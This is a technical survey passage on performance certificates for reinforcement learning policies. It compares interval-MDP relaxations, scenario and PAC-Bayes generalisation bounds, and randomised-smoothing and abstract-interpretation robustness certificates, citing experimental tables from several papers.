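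Each row's bounds are at least as tight as those in the row above. The expression-wise bounds are also at least as tight as those from tying alone, but the parameter-wise bounds may be looser. For example, suppose the data show only that the average of two parameters is exactly 0.5. Each parameter can then be anywhere from 0 to 1, and if the two can vary separately, their average can also be anywhere from 0 to 1.

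If the formulas multiply parameters together, the overlap has curved edges. The method then replaces the overlap with a slightly larger, straight-edged region, which keeps the optimisation problems easy to solve and the bounds valid.

All three relaxations still allow the wind to change between one gap and the next. In the two-gap example, each gives 0.865, not 0.902. They help by narrowing the ranges.

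To measure the effect, Schnitzer and colleagues recorded 100,000 runs with randomly chosen actions in each of six benchmarks, at several sizes, with β = 0.001. From the same data, they computed lower and upper limits on the performance of the best policy. Five of the results are:

| Benchmark | Tying alone | Parameter-wise | Expression-wise | State-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, 200 × 40 grid (success probability) | 0.628–0.920 | 0.550–0.928 | 0.754–0.850 | 0.769–0.838 |
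| Mars rover, 50 × 50 grid (success probability) | 0–0.797 | 0.177–0.833 | 0.488–0.515 | over 2 hours |
| Betting game, 100 rounds (coins) | 16.5–162 | 41.8–47.7 | 41.8–47.7 | 41.8–47.7 |
| Customer engagement, 1,000 levels (cost) | 39.1–45.4 | 24–687 | 41.3–43.8 | 41.3–43.8 |
| Underwater glider, 106 × 99 grid (time) | 66.4–35,254 | 75.6–76.1 | 75.6–76.0 | over 2 hours |

A certificate would use the lower limit for success probabilities and coins, and the upper limit for costs and times. With tying alone, the rover's certificate would be vacuous. The expression-wise relaxation certifies 0.488 from the same runs, and the true value is about 0.50. It also reduces the upper limit on the glider's time from 35,254 to 76. The limit on a time can become this large because times, unlike probabilities, have no maximum, and the worst case can delay the glider for a very long time wherever the data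 are sparse.

Tying alone works poorly when a few parameters appear in many different formulas. The betting game has two parameters and 5,283 formulas, and the glider has four parameters and 9,768, so most of the information is in transitions that tying cannot pool. The engagement model has only 61 formulas, and the expression-wise relaxation reduces its width only from 15% of the true value to 6%.

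The betting game also shows that the loss grows with episode length. With tying alone, the width is 1.88 times the true value for 50 rounds, 3.24 times for 100 and 3.98 times for 150. A build-up of small errors could explain this, but the longer games also have more states and formulas, so the data are spread more thinly. With the expression-wise relaxation, the width grows only from 10% to 15%.

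The extra computation is often modest. The aircraft model in the table took about 11 minutes with tying alone, 15 with the expression-wise relaxation and 74 with the state-wise one. The expression-wise relaxation becomes impractical when there are too many formulas. A game that combines two betting games over 20 rounds has 185,209 formulas, and only the parameter-wise relaxation finished within the two-hour limit. That relaxation still narrowed the range from 13–110 coins to 25.4–31.7.

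Schnitzer and colleagues also used regression to fit an ellipsoid around the likely parameters, which avoids dividing β among the formulas. The expression-wise results were mostly looser than those from intervals, but on the largest aircraft model the ellipsoid gave a certified success probability of 0.768, compared with 0.754 from intervals.

In a second set of experiments on smaller models, the agent used the data collected so far to choose where to explore next. In this setting, the state-wise relaxation reached the same certified level with as few as a tenth of the runs that tying alone needed. All these results concern a single unknown environment. To certify performance in new environments, the tester would have to repeat the learning in every verification environment.

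### Skipping the model

The corridor paper's rollout method avoids all of these losses by estimating J directly rather than estimating the transition probabilities. It needs only one bound per environment, regardless of size, and does not combine worst cases.

Schnitzer and colleagues compared rollout certificates with the drone paper's interval method on a grid where the agent has to cross one of two slippery bridges, with slip probabilities that vary between environments. For the same number of environments and runs, the rollout certificates were consistently tighter. On a larger grid with many more states and transitions, the interval certificates became substantially more conservative, while the rollout certificates stayed about as close to the measured performance as before. The results appear only as curves and cover one type of grid at two sizes. They also don't include the relaxations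 from the parameter-learning paper, which might have narrowed the difference.

For tasks without a time limit, direct estimation requires assuming that a run's score cannot fall as the run continues. Schnitzer and colleagues call such a metric monotone. They argue that no weaker assumption is enough for arbitrary metrics, because without this one a run could incur an unlimited loss after any number of observed steps.

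When rewards can be negative, the certified level must be reduced by the largest loss possible after a run stops, and this reduction is larger for shorter runs. With a minimum reward of −1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, it is 36.6 points for runs of 100 steps but only 0.66 for runs of 500. Adding a constant to every reward so that none is negative gives the same bound once the constant is removed. An interval MDP doesn't need nonnegative rewards, because value iteration computes the long-run result from the model.

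Another advantage of interval MDPs is that the data don't have to come from the policy under test. In the parameter-learning experiments, the agent acted at random and the resulting models gave bounds for the best policy. If the intervals are correct, the bounds are valid for all policies at once, so the tester can choose the policy after seeing the data. Rollouts provide a bound only for the policy that produced them, so a new policy needs new runs in every verification environment.

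## Can the training environments also supply the certificate, and how loose is it then?

Schnitzer and colleagues usually kept half of the environments for verification, which is a small loss when a simulator supplies them. A team with only a few hundred scanned objects might prefer to train on all of them and compute the certificate from the same set. The bound then has to account for how training on those objects affects the policy's scores on them.

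### Why training scores are too high

Suppose a team compares 50 policies on the same 100 environments. Each policy succeeds in 80% of all environments, and their results are independent. Chance moves each score by about 4 percentage points, so the best of the 50 typically scores about 89%, but it still succeeds in only 80% of new environments. If the team computes a 99% Clopper–Pearson bound from the winner's 100 results, the bound is false about 25% of the time instead of 1%.

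Gradient training searches through far more than 50 policies. A large enough network could even recognise each training environment and replay a stored sequence of actions. Its training score would then be perfect but give no information about new environments. A valid correction must therefore depend on how much the environments influenced the policy. The scenario approach counts the environments that determine the solution. PAC-Bayes theory measures how far training moved the policy from a starting point the team chose in advance.

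### Support constraints

Rickard and colleagues look for the policy with the highest level J̃ such that J ≥ J̃ in all N sampled environments. A sampled environment is a support constraint if removing only that environment would change the solution.

The number of support constraints matters because it bounds the average risk. Suppose we draw N + 1 environments, set one aside at random and solve the problem for the other N. If the policy scores below J̃ in the environment set aside, including that environment would have changed the solution, so it is a support constraint of the full set. If the full set has s support constraints, the chance of having set one of them aside is s/(N + 1). The average risk is therefore at most the average of s/(N + 1). With a fixed policy, only the lowest-scoring environment is a support constraint, so s = 1 and the bound is the 1 in 301 from the drone example.

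A certificate needs a bound that holds with high confidence, not just on average. Rickard and colleagues use a 2022 theorem by Simone Garatti and Marco Campi, which turns the observed s into a risk bound by solving a polynomial equation. For their settings, N = 200 and η = 0.00001, the equation gives:

| Support constraints, s | s/(N + 1) | Risk bound ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 8.6% |
| 12 | 6.0% | 18.7% |
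| 20 | 10.0% | 24.5% |
| 66 | 32.8% | 51.6% |
| 200 | 99.5% | 100% |

For a policy fixed in advance, 200 verification environments give ε = 5.6% at the same confidence. With even one support constraint, the bound is looser, because the theorem must hold for every number of support constraints the data might have produced.

### Bounds for gradient-trained policies

Rickard and colleagues' gradient method starts from random actions. It finds the sampled environment in which the current policy does worst, changes the policy slightly to do better there, and repeats. Eventually several environments tie for the lowest score, and no small change to the policy raises the score in all of them. The method counts the tied environments as support constraints.

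Some of the results are below. The last two columns, calculated from the published bounds, give the count s that would produce each bound and the number of held-out environments that would give the same ε for a fixed policy.

| Benchmark | Risk bound ε | Measured risk | Implied s | Equivalent held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus protocol, smaller | 0.187 | 0.009 | 12 | 56 |
| Consensus protocol, larger | 0.516 | 0.002 | 66 | 16 |
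| Drone, uniform wind | 0.245 | 0.077 | 20 | 41 |
| Drone, "x-neg" wind | 0.440 | 0.068 | 52 | 20 |
| Drone, "y-pos" wind | 0.163 | 0.095 | 9 | 65 |
| Data-transfer protocol | 1 | 0.000 | 200 | none |

For the drone in uniform wind, the measured risk of 7.7% is close to the 10% expected on average with 20 support constraints. Most of the gap between the measured risk and the 24.5% bound comes from the very high confidence level of 99.999%. The consensus results need another explanation, because their measured risks are far below s/(N + 1).

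The theorem also gives a lower limit on the risk, which is about 17% with 66 support constraints. The larger consensus policy fell short in only 0.2% of new environments, so most of the 66 environments were probably not true support constraints. Rickard and colleagues used a numerical tolerance of 0.0001, which can make environments with nearly equal scores look tied. Results from their toy model also suggest that the gradient method can count too many support constraints. An exact game-theoretic solver and the gradient method both certified a success probability of about 0.325 there, but the solver's risk bound was 0.147, corresponding to 7 support constraints, and the gradient method's was 0.366, corresponding to 39. The solver produces a slightly different kind of policy, which may account for part of the difference.

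Counting too many environments only loosens the bound. A more serious concern is the theorem's assumption that the solution is unique and that training on the support constraints alone would reproduce it. Gradient training may not satisfy this. An environment that was the worst one early in training can steer the policy towards a particular solution and no longer be among the tied environments at the end. Rickard and colleagues use a more general theorem for their interval-MDP policies, where the assumption clearly fails. Its formula is

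ε = 1 − (η / (N · C(N, s)))^(1/(N − s)),

which would raise the bound from 18.7% to 27% for 12 support constraints and from 24.5% to 36% for 20.

### Why interval-MDP policies get a bound of 1

For comparison, Rickard and colleagues also trained policies on an interval MDP built from the 200 environments. Each interval runs from a transition's lowest probability in any of those environments to its highest. The intervals in the drone paper instead express uncertainty about a single environment. On every benchmark except the toy model, the risk bound was 1, while the measured risk was at most 0.017.

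The bound is vacuous because nearly every environment sets the end of some interval. The method counts an environment as a support constraint if even one of its transition probabilities is the highest or lowest in the sample. Suppose only 1,000 transitions varied, independently of one another. They would have 2,000 interval ends, spread at random over 200 environments, and the chance that a given environment set none of them would be 0.995^2000, or about 0.004%. All 200 environments would then almost certainly count, and s = N always gives ε = 1. The drone model is much larger, with 45,852 state-action pairs. Ties also add to the count, because the criterion, read literally, treats a transition with the same probability everywhere as an extreme of every environment.

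Most of these interval ends probably have little effect on the policy or on J̃, but the proof does not identify which ones matter. Because an interval MDP combines the worst value of every transition, the policies were very safe but had a low J̃. In uniform wind, the interval policy's certified success probability was 0.065, compared with 0.195 for the gradient-trained policy. If the team had fixed the interval policy first and then drawn 200 new environments, it could have certified a risk of 5.6% at the lowest score found.

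### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes theory deals with probability distributions over policies. Before seeing any environments, the team chooses a distribution P₀, called the prior. Training produces another distribution P, called the posterior, and the team draws a policy from P whenever it runs the robot. Despite the names, P doesn't have to come from Bayes' rule, and P₀ doesn't have to describe anyone's beliefs.

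Let J(P) be the average performance over new environments and over policies drawn from P, with scores between 0 and 1. Let Ĵ(P) be the same average over the N training environments. With probability at least 1 − η over the draw of those environments,

J(P) ≥ Ĵ(P) − √((KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/η)) / 2N)

for every posterior P at once. The team may therefore search for the P with the best bound, using the same environments, without any further correction for having searched.

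KL(P‖P₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(P/P₀) over policies drawn from P. It is zero if training leaves the distribution unchanged. If the prior gives equal probability to 50 policies and the posterior puts all its probability on one of them, the divergence is ln 50 = 3.9. Neural networks need a continuous prior, usually a normal distribution for each weight. With a prior variance of 0.01, moving the mean of one weight by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the divergence. Moving ten weights by that much adds 5, which is small enough for a useful bound. Moving 14,000 weights adds 7,000, and with 1,000 environments the margin would be 1.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

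This certificate is weaker than a bound on the risk r because it covers only an average. If the certified average success rate is 82.2%, Markov's inequality shows only that the success probability is below 50% in at most 35.6% of environments. The certificate also doesn't cover a single policy drawn from P, which may perform worse than the average.

### Early robot experiments

In *PAC-Bayes Control*, Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020) trained robot policies by optimising this bound. They described the work as the first attempt to provide such guarantees for learned policies on robots with continuous motion and rich sensors such as depth cameras.

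In their main simulation, a ground vehicle had to drive between 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders. The team chose a distribution over 50 simple steering policies, starting from a uniform prior, with η = 0.01. For the final certificate they used a tighter form of the inequality, which works well when failures are rare:

kl(training failure rate ‖ true failure rate) ≤ (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/η)) / N.

Here kl is the divergence between two yes-or-no outcomes with those probabilities. The true failure rates below are estimates from 100,000 new environments. The training column is calculated backwards from the certified rate, with the divergence set to its minimum of zero.

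| Training environments | Failures in training, at most | Failures in new environments | Certified failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9% | 8.7% | 17.8% |
| 500 | 7.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| 1,000 | 8.0% | 8.8% | 12.1% |
| 10,000 | 8.3% | 8.3% | 9.6% |

With 100 training environments, the policy failed almost twice as often in new environments as in training. Some of that difference may be luck, but choosing a policy for its training performance would also produce a difference in that direction. With more training environments, the difference nearly disappears, and so does most of the bound's looseness.

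The same team then widened the search to any setting of ten steering parameters. With 100 environments, this raised the measured success rate from 91.3% to 92.5% but lowered the certified rate from 82.2% to 77.6%.

A neural network that chose grasps for a robot arm had a similar gap. After training on 2,000 objects, it had a certified success rate of 70.6% and succeeded on 82.0% of 1,000 new objects. The same network trained without the divergence penalty succeeded on 78.0%, so the penalty appears to have reduced overfitting as well as supplying a certificate. Majumdar and colleagues also flew a small drone around real obstacles. Its certified success rate, from 1,000 simulated environments, was 88.6%, and it succeeded in 18 of 20 flights. That result is consistent with a true rate from 68% to 99%, so the flights are a weak check of the bound.

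### Priors from synthetic environments

A better prior reduces the divergence. One way to get a better prior is to train it on some of the environments and compute the bound on the rest. This is valid because the remaining environments didn't influence the prior, but it leaves fewer environments for the bound. *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Agarwal, Veer and colleagues, 2021) used synthetic environments for the prior instead, so all the environments from the target distribution remained available for the bound.

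Fifty policies were each trained on a separate synthetic dataset of 50 environments. The prior gave these policies equal probability, and the target environments were used only to adjust the probabilities. The divergence from the prior therefore could not exceed ln 50, about 3.9, even though each network had about 14,000 parameters. The bound remains valid even if the synthetic environments differ from the target ones, but a poor generator leads to poor policies or a loose bound.

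For a simulated drone with a depth camera, Agarwal and colleagues compared this method with the older one of splitting the data:

| Target environments | Synthetic prior: certified | Measured | Split data: certified | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 980 | 79.1% | 86.2% | 70.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,480 | 80.4% | 86.2% | 74.0% | 81.7% |
| 4,480 | 83.2% | 86.1% | 78.5% | 81.6% |

The synthetic prior improved the certificate partly because the policies were better. With 980 environments, it also narrowed the gap between certified and measured performance from 10.1 to 7.1 points. With 4,480 environments, the gap was about 3 points for both methods, so nearly all of the remaining advantage came from the policies.

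The certified percentages refer to the drone's average score across environments, where a score is the share of 12 planned movements that the drone completes before it hits something. A drone that crashes on the last movement still scores 92%. Agarwal and colleagues describe the 83.2% as the share of new environments that the drone crosses successfully, but that share could be much lower.

The table also shows only one of the six synthetic generators that Agarwal and colleagues tried. That generator used 30 obstacles, while the target environments had 23, and the bounds generally improved with more obstacles. If the team chose this generator after seeing the bounds, they should have replaced η with η/6, though this would lower the certified figures by less than one point.

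In a second task, a robot arm had to pick up mugs. The synthetic objects were hollow cylinders, and the target set was 500 mug models. The certified success rate was 94.6%. (The paper prints the failure probability as 0.99, apparently meaning 0.01.) On a real arm, the policy succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts, which Agarwal and colleagues take as validation. If the attempts were independent, a policy with a true success rate of 90%, well below the certified rate, would succeed at least 29 times in 18% of such trials. The attempts involved only ten different mugs, which makes the evidence weaker still.

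### PB-SAC

PAC-Bayes bounds can also cover new runs in a single environment. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, by Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026), introduces PB-SAC, which adds such a bound to Soft Actor-Critic, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm. "Generalizable" here refers to unseen runs with the same dynamics, so the certificate is comparable to the lower bound L for one environment, with β = 0.1. It doesn't cover a robot with different friction or weight.

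Every 20,000 steps, PB-SAC collects 100 new runs, using one part of them to adjust the posterior and the rest to compute the bound. The margin includes the divergence between the posterior and a prior that gradually follows it, and it also grows when successive steps depend more strongly on each other.

The second part of the runs is a held-out sample that had no influence on the posterior. The posterior itself would therefore be a valid prior for those runs, with a divergence of zero, so the bound doesn't need the divergence term. If the divergence is 10, for example, removing it would cut the margin by more than half.

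On four simulated walking and running robots, PB-SAC earned about as much reward as ordinary Soft Actor-Critic, and its certified returns became tighter during training. Zitouni and colleagues compute the certified return by subtracting a margin from the empirical return, so the gap between the two in their plots is the margin and would be equally small if the bound were wrong. They treat a small gap as evidence that the empirical return will predict future performance, but checking the certificate would require another set of runs.

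### Reusing environments or holding them out

With N = 1,000, η = 0.01 and a divergence of 10, the PAC-Bayes margin is 0.097. Hoeffding's inequality on 1,000 held-out environments gives 0.048, but that requires 1,000 additional environments. For a team with 1,000 in total, the more useful question is how many it would have to hold out to get the same margin as from reusing all of them:

| Divergence | PAC-Bayes margin, all 1,000 reused | Held-out environments for the same margin |
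|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.066 | 526 |
| 3.9 | 0.080 | 364 |
| 10 | 0.097 | 246 |
| 100 | 0.233 | 42 |
| 1,000 | 0.710 | 5 |

At a divergence of 10, reuse lets the team train on 1,000 environments instead of 754. Its value depends on how much the extra 246 improve the policy. At a divergence of 100, reuse adds only 42 training environments, and a team that can spare a few hundred will get a far better certificate by holding them out. The support-constraint bounds allow the same comparison. For the drone in uniform wind, training on all 200 environments gave the same ε as holding out 41 of them.

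Reusing the training environments for the certificate works best when environments are scarce and the team is choosing among few policies. In the ground-vehicle experiment with 100 environments, reuse certified a success rate of 82.2%. If the team had instead trained on 50 environments and seen 4 failures in the other 50, which is about the measured failure rate, the Clopper–Pearson bound would have been 78.5%. With 1,000 environments, the same comparison gives 87.9% for reuse and 87.8% for an even split. With 10,000, it gives 90.4% for reuse and 90.7% for the split.

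Reuse also suits a team that expects to revise its policy many times. The PAC-Bayes inequality holds for every posterior at once, so the team can keep adjusting P on the same environments and recompute the bound each time. Once results from a held-out set influence the next revision, the team needs either a new set or a correction such as the union bound. A new set is usually better in a simulator. The ground-vehicle simulation took about 0.01 seconds per run, so testing one finished policy in 1,000 new environments would have taken about ten seconds.

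## How tight are worst-case certificates against perturbations, and do they cover new environments?

The certificates described so far allow for variation between environments. Much of the work on "certified robustness" in reinforcement learning instead considers one environment and an adversary who interferes with the policy as it runs. The certificates in this work guarantee a minimum average return (the total reward in a run) against every perturbation up to a stated size. They have no risk bound ε because they allow no exceptions.

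In most of this work, the adversary alters observations. The policy chooses its action from the altered sensor readings, but the environment transitions from the true state. Other certificates cover altered actions or, like the worst case over an interval MDP, altered dynamics. In the literature, ε usually denotes the size of the perturbation, but this report uses ε for the risk bound and ρ for the perturbation size.

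Two certificates with the same ρ can cover very different attacks. Some allow every reading to change by up to ρ at every step. Others cap the sum of the squared changes over the whole episode at ρ². Under the second rule, ρ = 0.1 allows a single change of 0.1, or a change of 0.005 at each of 400 steps.

### Certified and attacked returns

The true worst-case return is usually too hard to compute, but a correct certificate gives a lower bound on it, and the return under any attack that has been tried gives an upper bound. The certificate can therefore be too low by at most the gap between these bounds, though some or all of that gap may come from a weak attack.

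A gap between the certified return and the return measured under attack can come from a weak attack. *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) gives a two-step example. The state starts at 1, and the policy's action equals its observation. Each step earns the state plus the action, and that sum, with some random noise, becomes the next state. The expected return is 6 without an attack. If the adversary may shift each observation by up to 0.5, the certified return is 4. One attack in the example shifts the observations by −0.2 and −0.3 and lowers the return to 5.1, which is 1.1 above the certified value. Shifting both by −0.5 lowers it to exactly 4, so the certificate is exact and the whole gap comes from the weaker attack.

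Yang and colleagues also attacked policies for four simulated robots. Their method, CAROL, extends an algorithm called MBPO, which has no robust training. SA-PPO and RADIAL-PPO are earlier methods that limit the effect of a perturbation on a single step. The table shows average returns over 100 episodes, before and under attack:

| Robot | ρ | MBPO | SA-PPO | RADIAL-PPO | CAROL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
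| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,246 → 2,874 | 3,424 → 3,214 | 3,547 → 3,100 | 3,290 → 3,201 |
| Ant | 0.05 | 4,052 → 406 | 5,369 → 5,327 | 4,694 → 4,479 | 5,697 → 5,362 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.075 | 7,706 → 2,315 | 3,194 → 3,232 | 3,687 → 3,410 | 5,822 → 3,962 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 3,816 → 3,616 | 4,272 → 4,444 | 2,935 → 3,023 | 3,784 → 3,774 |

In three cases the return was slightly higher under attack. An adversary can do nothing, so the worst-case return is no higher than the return without an attack, and these three attacked figures add no information. The return may have risen partly because the attack searches for the perturbation that most changes the policy's choice of action, which isn't necessarily the most harmful one. Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, also use attacks that aim directly at low-value actions. The lowest return over several attacks gives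 a better upper limit on the worst-case return.

The table omits certified returns because Yang and colleagues computed them mainly for ρ = 1/255 (about 0.004) and over short stretches of an episode. The attacks were 13 to 19 times larger and lasted for whole episodes, so the certified returns and the attack results don't bound the same worst case.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before the policy uses it. An adversary who shifts an observation by ρ only moves the centre of this noise. If ρ is small compared with σ, the noisy observations have similar distributions with and without the attack, so the policy's actions must as well, even if its neural network is very sensitive to small changes in its input.

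The total variation distance between the two distributions is

2Φ(ρ/2σ) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This distance is the most by which the attack can change the probability of any event, including success. For success-or-failure scores, the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics gives a sharper limit. If the smoothed policy succeeds with probability J without an attack, it succeeds under attack with probability at least

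Φ(Φ⁻¹(J) − ρ/σ).

For J = 0.9 the guaranteed success probabilities are:

| ρ/σ | From the total variation distance | From the sharper formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.703 | 0.783 |
| 1 | 0.517 | 0.611 |
| 2 | 0.217 | 0.236 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.003 |

CROP, which Fan Wu and colleagues introduced in 2021, applies smoothing to both single decisions and whole runs. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) summarises the method. For a single decision, CROP averages each action's predicted future reward over noisy observations. If the two best actions have averages Q₁ and Q₂ on a scale from 0 to 1, the choice can't change as long as ρ is below (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(Q₁) − Φ⁻¹(Q₂)). With averages of 0.7 and 0.5 and σ = 0.05, that limit is 0.013.

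To bound the total reward over a whole run, CROP either computes a statistical bound from sampled noisy runs or searches through the actions an adversary could cause at each step and takes the lowest total. The search gives tighter bounds, but Yang and colleagues point out that CROP assumes a deterministic environment.

Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023), in *ReCePS*, bound the average return directly. First, the tester runs the smoothed policy without an attack and records the returns G. Next, the tester calculates D, the largest divergence that an attack of size ρ can create between the noisy observations with and without it. The last step is to find the lowest average return among all distributions of runs within D of the attack-free one. There are infinitely many such distributions, but convex duality reduces the search to two numbers, a > 0 and b, which the tester chooses to maximise

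a(b − D − E[f*(b − G/a)]).

The expectation E is over attack-free runs, and f* is a function that depends on the type of divergence. Every choice of a and b gives a valid lower bound, so a poor choice only makes the certificate looser. Li and colleagues choose a and b using a small sample of runs, then estimate the expectation from a larger sample and use Hoeffding's inequality to allow for sampling error. An earlier method by Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) instead certified the probability that the return exceeds each of several thresholds. Mu and colleagues report tighter bounds than earlier methods and also cover attacks that change a limited number of actions.

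#### Risk-averse policies

Li and colleagues extend ReCePS to the risk-sensitive score

(1/κ) ln E[exp(κG)],

where κ is negative and values further from zero mean greater aversion to risk. If G is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, κ = −0.6 gives a score of 0.868. The score is never above the average return, so a lower bound on it is also a lower bound on the average.

The experiments used noise with σ = 0.05 in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, and σ = 0.2 in CartPole, where a moving cart balances a pole. Policies trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified bounds, particularly for large ρ, even when the certificate was for the plain average. In Lunar Lander, the bounds rose as the training value of κ went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8.

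A third experiment suggests a reason. In it, a policy decides when to repair a machine whose wear is measured from 0 to 10. A risk-averse policy repairs the machine earlier, and Li and colleagues argue that this makes a misread wear level less likely to change the decision. Too much risk aversion adds the cost of unnecessary repairs.

Li and colleagues give the bounds as curves and don't report returns under attack, so they provide no upper limit on the worst-case return. A higher curve could mean that a policy is more robust or only that its bound is tighter. The Lunar Lander curves extend to ρ = 1, which is 20 times σ. At ρ = 0.2, the total variation distance is already 0.954, so a bound based on the remaining overlap can guarantee little more than the lowest possible return.

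#### What smoothing assumes

Smoothing requires enough independent runs, but no model of the environment or access to the network's weights. The certificate applies to the policy with noise, so an operator who removes the noise at deployment loses the guarantee. Keeping the noise can hurt performance. For example, a CartPole run ends when the pole leans by about 0.21 radians, and if the noise applies to the raw readings, a typical error in the angle is almost that large.

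Li and colleagues also assume that the adversary alters only the first observation, arguing that an early perturbation affects everything that follows. But an adversary might do more damage by waiting until the spacecraft is about to land. Kumar and colleagues proved that, for Gaussian noise and a limit on the sum of the squared perturbations, even an adversary who reacts to events can do no more harm than one who uses the whole budget on the first observation. The assumption may therefore be harmless in that case, but Li and colleagues' own derivation doesn't cover later attacks.

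### Abstract interpretation over a learned model

CAROL certifies a policy without adding noise to its observations, but it needs a model of the environment. It uses abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis that follows a whole set of possible values through a calculation at once. In CAROL the sets are boxes, with a lower and an upper limit for each quantity:

1. Learn a model that predicts the next state and reward, and measure its errors on held-out data.
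2. Draw a starting state and widen it by ρ in every direction to get a box containing every observation the adversary could produce.
3. Pass the box through the policy's network to get a box of possible actions.
4. Pass the boxes of states and actions through the model, then widen the result by a margin for model error.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 from the new box of states for as many steps as the certificate covers, and add up the lowest rewards.
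6. Average the totals over many starting states.

Boxes can grow much faster than the real range of outcomes. Suppose the next state is the state plus the action, the policy's action is the negative of its observation, and observations can be off by up to 0.5. After the first step, the true state stays within 0.5 of zero, because each action cancels the old state and leaves only the latest error. Interval arithmetic treats the state and the action as unrelated, much as an interval MDP lets nature choose separately in every state. Starting from a state of zero, its bounds are ±0.5 after one step, ±1.5 after two and ±511.5 after ten.

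Yang and colleagues used simple boxes during training and CROWN, which gives tighter bounds but takes more computation, for the final certificates. Even so, with ρ = 1/255, CAROL no longer gave good bounds at 10 steps on Ant and 20 on HalfCheetah, out of 1,000 in a full episode. Its certified returns were still consistently higher than those of SA-PPO and RADIAL-PPO. Setting the model error to zero raised the bounds but left the general trend much the same, which suggests that the growth of the boxes is the main difficulty.

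Yang and colleagues also plotted some certified returns against returns under attack from the same starting states. The certified return was always lower, as a lower bound should be, and the gap grew with the number of steps. They suggest that the gap could have grown either because the attack was weak or because the certificate's errors accumulated.

The full guarantee is weaker than the plotted figures. Let Ĉ be the average from step 6 over N starting states, V the variance of the totals, and q the probability that a model prediction is within the error margin. With confidence 1 − η, the worst-case return over T steps is at least

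Ĉ − √(V/(ηN)) − (1 − q^T)C,

where C is a constant that depends on the largest possible model error and on how strongly the policy and model react to changes. The plots show Ĉ per step, without the two deductions. They use 25 starting states and q = 0.9. For η = 0.01, the first deduction would be two standard deviations of the totals. In the second, C has a weight of 0.65 for 10 steps and 0.88 for 20.

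The proof also requires the error margin to hold with probability q in every state. Held-out data measure the error only in states like those already visited, and an adversary may push the robot into different ones.

### Analytic bounds and the horizon

An analytic bound multiplies the largest change that a perturbation can make to the policy's action probabilities in one step by the greatest loss that such changes could cause, so it doesn't require following the run.

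Suppose that rewards lie between −R_max and R_max and that each later step counts for γ times as much as the one before, where γ is the discount factor. One altered action can change everything that follows, which is worth up to 2R_max/(1 − γ). The adversary can alter actions throughout the run, whose discounted length is 1/(1 − γ) steps. The product contains 1/(1 − γ)², or 10,000 when γ = 0.99. In Pedley and colleagues' version, the loss is at most

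2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] R_max F,

where F is the average over visited states of the largest total variation distance that the adversary can cause between the policy's action probabilities. At γ = 0.99 the multiplier is about 19,800 R_max. Two returns can differ by at most 200 R_max, so the bound is vacuous unless F is below about 1%.

The bound is looser when the agent recovers faster. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step and an adversary can trip it with probability 0.001 at each step, which gives a bound of 19.8 on the loss. If the agent never gets up after a fall, the true loss is 9.0. If each fall makes it miss only one reward, the true loss is 0.1, and the bound is about 200 times too large.

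Estimating F loosens the bound further. Pedley and colleagues bound F by the product of the norms of the network's layers. Pruning, which sets weights to zero, never increases these norms, so it never worsens the bound, but it can make the network more sensitive. For example, a layer with the weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) stretches an input by a factor of at most 1.41, and the method's estimate is 2. Pruning the −1 lowers the estimate to 1.73 but raises the true maximum to 1.62.

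*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) measured a bound of the same type in a different setting. Its simulated robots have a recovery controller that takes over outside a safe region, and the bound limits how much the return changes when this controller is switched off. The bound equals 2R_max u/(1 − γ)², where u is the share of time that the main policy, running alone, spends outside the region. With R_max = 10 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 200,000u.

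| Robot | Measured u | Bound | Measured difference in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.00024 | 48 | 9.3 |
| Go1 | 0.032 | 6,400 | 585 |

The bound is about 5 times the measured difference on Ant and 11 times on Go1, far less than one might expect from the factor of 200,000. However, the value of u for Ant is very uncertain, since six of the ten trained policies never left the region during the measurement. The bound also applies to discounted returns, which can't exceed 1,000 here. The measured returns on Ant were about 2,900, so they must be undiscounted. Discounted differences would probably be smaller, which would make the bound look looser. For Go1 the bound is vacuous, because it exceeds 2,000, the most by which two discounted returns can differ. Daneshmand and colleagues call the factor loose and rely only on the prediction that the difference shrinks as u does.

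If the tester knows only the probability of leaving the region at each step, the bound gains another factor of 1/(1 − γ), and the multiplier becomes 20 million.

### Robustness in unseen environments

Robust training can still help in new environments, even if its certificates don't cover them. In an early example from 2021, Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues tested RADIAL on Procgen levels absent from training, and its agents withstood small pixel changes better than ordinary PPO agents did. The test measured average scores under particular attacks. RADIAL's bounds cover one step at a time, so they don't guarantee a total score even on the training levels. The later experiments with CAROL, risk-averse policies and pruning used the same tasks for training and evaluation, so they don't show whether robust training helps in new environments.

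The certificates do not show how well a policy will perform in a new environment. The corridor policy, for example, keeps walking whatever it observes. No attack on its observations can change its actions, so it has a perfect certificate for any ρ. Yet its success probability falls from 0.904 on a dry day to 0.328 on an oily one. A new Procgen level is an even larger change, because it alters the image by far more than a few units per pixel and may also require different actions.

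A certificate covers a new environment only if its differences from the original fall within the certified perturbations. A slightly miscalibrated sensor might fall within them, and so would an oily floor if the certificate covers every slip probability up to 0.2. CAROL's margin for model error also covers some changes in dynamics, but the model's errors in the original environment may already use up that margin.

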